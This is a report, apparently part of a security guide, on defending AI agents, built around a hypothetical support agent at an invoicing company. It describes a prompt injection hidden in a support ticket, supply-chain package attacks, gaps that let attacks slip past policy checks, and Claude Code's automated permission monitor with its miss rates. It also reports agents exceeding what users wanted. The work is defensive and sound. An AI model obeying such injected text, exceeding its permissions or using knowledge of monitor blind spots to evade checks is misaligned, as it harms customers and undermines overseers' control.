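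| Ticket 4128 | The text of a ticket | Ana's token and the database server's account | One request | A token limited to one customer (the company) | A limit on records per ticket |

A one-day wait appears four times and would also have protected Cline's users, so it covers five of the six real attacks, assuming npm removed Tensorlake's release within a day. A company can apply it without a supplier's help, so it is a good place to start. But it works only because researchers or users noticed all five attacks within hours.

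### Stolen credentials, misled agents and malicious code

The intruder held valid tokens, so Drift's customers needed limits on where a token worked and how much it could read. They had no malicious code to inspect or misled model to correct. The tokens were revoked too late for customers such as Cloudflare.

An agent that follows a hidden instruction uses a genuine token from the expected IP address, so the address check that protected Okta would not stop it. The company has to limit the token to what the task needs or remove one of the agent's capabilities, as Cline could have done with its triage agent's shell access.

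Malicious packages and extensions can do harm without misleading a model, so the first defence is to stop their code from running, by waiting before installing them or by checking the code's fingerprint.

Several attacks combined these methods in sequence, and blocking one step is enough to stop such an attack. Attackers probably stole Cline's publishing credentials through a misled agent and LiteLLM's through malicious code in Trivy.

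SC Media distinguishes preventive controls, which restrict what an AI system can do, from detective controls, which record what it has done. It argues that current products are mostly detective, but gives no figures. In the package attacks, detection also prevented some harm, because researchers found the malicious releases soon enough to protect everyone who waited a day before installing them, though not those who had already done so.

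### Six parts around the agent

The invoicing company could combine these controls in an architecture with six parts. Two publications describe most of these parts. Oswal and Cadeddu's *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a control system that their company, Aurite AI, is testing with a few customers. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other national cyber agencies.

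**Inventory of agents.** The company lists every agent with its owner, purpose, tools, model and packages, and refuses access to any agent that isn't listed. Employees can create agents without telling anyone, so the company also has to compare the list with what is running. Oswal and Cadeddu look for mismatches between sources. A running program that holds a credential but isn't in anyone's code is a bigger concern than an agent that somebody wrote and never launched.

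The identity service gives the agent a workload identity. For each task, it also uses token exchange to give the agent a short-lived token that names both Ana and the agent.

A **policy check outside the model** is a separate program that approves or refuses each tool call before it takes effect. An ordinary network rule can let an agent reach a payment service but can't control which payments it makes, so this program also checks the inputs. It refuses any kind of action that the company hasn't defined. Oswal and Cadeddu log these refusals so that an operator can see what the agents are attempting and decide whether to allow it. They keep one entry per kind of action, in case a refused agent keeps retrying and fills the log, and they store the names of the inputs but not their values. The program also checks a kill switch on every call, so an operator can stop an agent at its next action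 without waiting for its token to expire.

The check has to be outside the agent because injected text can influence whether the model follows a rule in its instructions, and a malicious package can alter a rule in the agent's own code. Thoughtworks calls an instruction not to reveal credit card numbers "a wish, not a control".

All tool calls and outgoing connections go through one tool gateway, which gets a decision from the policy check and enforces it. The gateway also adds the keys that older services need and limits how many records a call can return.

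**Isolated builds and execution.** Packages come from an internal mirror with a one-day wait. The build service deletes each build machine after its job, and the agent runs commands in a sandbox without credentials.

Each log entry records the employee, the agent, the tool, the ticket and the decision. The six agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs. Oswal and Cadeddu also sign each entry and include a hash of the one before it, so that a customer can check an exported copy without relying on Aurite's systems. They acknowledge that someone with access to both the database and the signing key could rewrite the log. Comparing it with an earlier export would reveal the change but wouldn't prevent it.

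### One request through the architecture

Ana asks the support agent to find out why the March invoice in ticket 4127 shows the wrong tax, and to fix the software if it caused the error.

1. The identity service finds the agent in the inventory and issues a five-minute token. It covers ticket 4127 and the tax settings of the customer who submitted it. The support application sets these limits before the agent reads the ticket.
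2. The model asks for the ticket. The gateway passes the call to the policy check, which allows it, and the log records the decision under the names of Ana and the agent.
3. The model asks for the customer's tax settings. The policy check compares the customer number with the token and allows the lookup.
4. The agent corrects a line of code and tests it in the sandbox.
5. The agent asks to open a change in the public repository. The policy check holds the request until a developer has seen the exact change and a list of the customer records that the agent read.
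6. The pipeline runs the security tests, and a developer reviews the code before adding it to the product.

The first two steps are the same for ticket 4128, but the model then reads the hidden request for fifty other customers' details. If it follows the request, the policy check refuses the first lookup because the token covers only one customer. The company can stop the agent and alert someone after several refusals. Claude Code has a similar rule, described below, that returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The gateway would block an attempt to send the data to an unknown website, and a package published an hour earlier wouldn't be on the mirror.

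Some attacks would still get through:

- **A false answer.** The ticket could persuade the agent to tell Ana that the company owes the customer a refund. Every call would be legitimate, and Ana would have to notice the error.
- **A borrowed name.** Anyone can fill in the public form. If the company matches tickets to customers by the email address on the form, an attacker can enter a real customer's address, and the token will cover that customer's record. The company should require customers to sign in before it connects a ticket to their account.
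- **A leak within the limit.** The agent could copy the one record it may read into the code change. The developer who approves the change is then the last safeguard.
- **A flaw in the new code.** The ticket could lead the agent to write a subtle security hole that the tests don't cover.
- **Malicious code inside the system.** A compromised package in the support application would make its calls under the agent's identity. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that their log would then accurately record permitted actions by a compromised agent.

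The gateway holds many keys, which makes it as attractive a target as LiteLLM was. The invoicing company should apply the waiting period and the outgoing limits to its own gateway, and keep the signing keys for its logs outside the gateway.

### What the architecture costs

Oswal and Cadeddu describe drawbacks but don't measure them. Each tool call has to wait for a network round trip, a policy decision and a log entry. Signing each log entry before allowing the action makes requests queue, while signing it afterwards leaves a short period when someone could alter the record unnoticed. Nguyen and Husain measured only a tiny delay, but their simulation left out the network.

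Each agent also needs a companion program to obtain and renew its credentials. Oswal and Cadeddu call this requirement the biggest obstacle to adoption they have met. Connecting the first agent takes several times as much code as connecting one without these controls, though later agents can reuse most of it.

If the policy check goes down, the safe response is to refuse every call. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year, and all the company's agents would stop for those hours. The company needs to plan how staff will answer tickets during those outages.

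A small company may not need all of this. Oswal and Cadeddu recommend simpler checks inside the agent's own program if the agent's actions are few and fixed, it stays within one organisation, and no outsider will need proof of what it did. An agent that only labels tickets could qualify, but Ana's probably wouldn't, because it reads strangers' text and can propose changes to a public product.

Their system has no published results on how many attacks it stops, and its supply-chain checks aren't yet connected to the policy check. They also found that one of their log verifiers had checked nothing for fifty days while showing a ready status. A company should therefore regularly test each control with a request that the control should refuse.

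### Human approval

The design requires a person's approval only before the agent writes to the public repository. Evidence from coding agents suggests that requiring approval for every call would mainly teach people to click "allow".

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. Most prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so a high rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

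An experiment in the August post gives stronger evidence. An outside research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than developers on their own projects, so developers at a company may refuse more often. The lower stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, since they were the same throughout.

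Other studies found similar habits. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users, and 13 of them said that they chose "Always Allow" to dismiss prompts. Only three read the prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` allows whatever code the script contains, even though the command looks routine.

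#### Automated review

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a second model that approves or blocks each action. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results or the agent's explanations, so an instruction hidden in a ticket can't reach it directly. In the experiment, the second model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%).

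People refused only six commands that the automated check allowed, so the two together would have caught 943 and missed 110.

The check did less well on harder cases. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. When it missed an action, the check had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. On 10,000 ordinary actions, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. A faster first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones.

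Results were better in a test of prompt injection, where no attack succeeded in 720 attempts against each of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the newest Claude models also resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, and the testers had developed the attacks against an older model. Attackers who adapt to the system would probably do better, as they did against the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites another benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some excessive actions when the user's request was ambiguous.

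Anthropic also reports that auto mode users complete about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode may not be the cause, because people who adopt it may already use agents more heavily. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

#### Fewer and better questions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the support agent handles 50 tickets a day and makes 20 calls for each. Someone who spent ten seconds approving each call would need nearly three hours a day. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox reduced prompts by 84%. The same reduction here would cut the time to about 27 minutes. If only public code changes needed approval, there might be five requests a day, and the developer could spend five minutes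 on each for about the same total time.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. They may just disagree with plans more often, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they would catch an attack.

The approval request should also show the reviewer which records the agent has read. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the evidence for judging an action may lie outside the action itself. A developer who doesn't know that the agent has just read fifty customer records could mistake a test file full of names and tax numbers for invented data.

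For routine work, narrower standing permissions can replace repeated requests for approval. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which "Always Allow" applies only within a specific boundary, such as a particular resource. Participants granted this limited permission 3.5 times as often as the ordinary version, which gave the agent unlimited use of the tool.

### What official and expert bodies ask for

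Of the main official and expert texts, only the EU Cyber Resilience Act is binding, and it regulates products rather than agents as such. The others are advice, although a customer's contract could require a supplier to follow them.

NIST is working on adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes the project, which proposes separate sets of adapted controls, called overlays, for systems with one agent and systems with several. When NIST updated the project page in October 2026, more than a year after announcing the project, it had published an outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents.

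On 1 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) released joint guidance on agents with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies ask organisations to keep a registry of agents, use short-lived credentials and check every request against a central policy. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decides this for itself could avoid asking.

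The six agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Ana's agent reads customers' tax settings, so deploying it would go against that advice. The company could start with an agent that sorts tickets without access to customer records, then add access gradually, as the agencies recommend.

**OWASP's list.** OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released its list for agents in December 2025. OWASP (2025) says more than 100 experts helped to develop it. The ten risks are:

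1. hijacking an agent's goal
2. misuse of tools
3. abuse of identity and privileges
4. compromised supply chains
5. unexpected code execution
6. poisoned memory
7. insecure messages between agents
8. cascading failures
9. misplaced human trust in an agent
10. rogue agents

Drift fits under identity abuse, and the malicious packages fit under supply chains. Cline involved several of the risks at once. Checking the architecture above against the list shows that it does little about poisoned memory. If the support agent kept notes from ticket 4128 and reused them for other customers, the hidden instruction could come back in a later session that uses a different token. The simplest protection is to start each ticket with an empty memory.

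The EU Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force on 10 December 2024, covers hardware and software products on the EU market. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

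If the invoicing company sells its plug-in in the EU, it probably has these duties, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. If it learned at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers were exploiting a vulnerability in the plug-in, it would have to send the warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Good logs and an inventory of components would help it meet those deadlines.

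Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Among other things, the manufacturer must assess whether the product meets the rules, attach the CE mark and keep technical documents for at least ten years, according to Matheson's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Products on the market before that date generally come under these rules only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards. The reporting duty covers those older products even if they are not modified, and Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that it continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product. The Commission published non-binding guidance on the Act in July 2026.

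### New architecture or familiar principles

Security specialists disagree about whether agents need a new kind of security. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) that once AI began taking actions, "the nature of security changed forever". Oswal and Cadeddu give more specific reasons. Manual registration is too slow for an agent that may exist for only one task. Nobody can list all of an agent's actions in advance by reading the code, because a model chooses them. And a company may not know how many agents it has, because anyone who can call a model's API can create one.

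The six cyber agencies recommend handling AI within existing security programmes, because AI systems are still IT systems and face many of the same threats. They apply this to an example in which a support agent uses a scheduling component that nobody reviewed properly, and the system checks permissions only when the agent starts. An attacker compromises the component and then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions on every request and separating the agents would address those weaknesses, and neither idea is new. But the agencies acknowledge that rules designed for people don't always carry over to agents.

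NIST takes a similar position. In a concept paper quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), it accepts that AI brings distinct risks but proposes to address them with "familiar SP 800-53 controls".

The incidents in the table mostly support familiar principles. Address restrictions, separate build jobs and waiting periods would have stopped all six real attacks, and none of these controls requires understanding how a language model works. Even Oswal and Cadeddu build their system from established methods, including workload identity, policy engines and hash-linked logs. They say the older systems work correctly for the people and services they were designed for.

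Ticket 4128 is the best argument for a new kind of control. If Ana asks an open-ended question that requires records from several customers, a narrow token would prevent the agent from doing its job, and a broad one would let the ticket's author influence what it reads. The company would need to track which text led to each call, as CaMeL does, and the standards that NIST has listed for agent identity don't provide this. The argument would be considerably stronger with a real case in which an agent leaked data despite narrow permissions, isolated builds and limits on outgoing traffic, but none of the six real attacks is one. Such leaks may be harder to find than malicious packages, because security companies can scan a public package but can't see valid database queries inside someone else's network.
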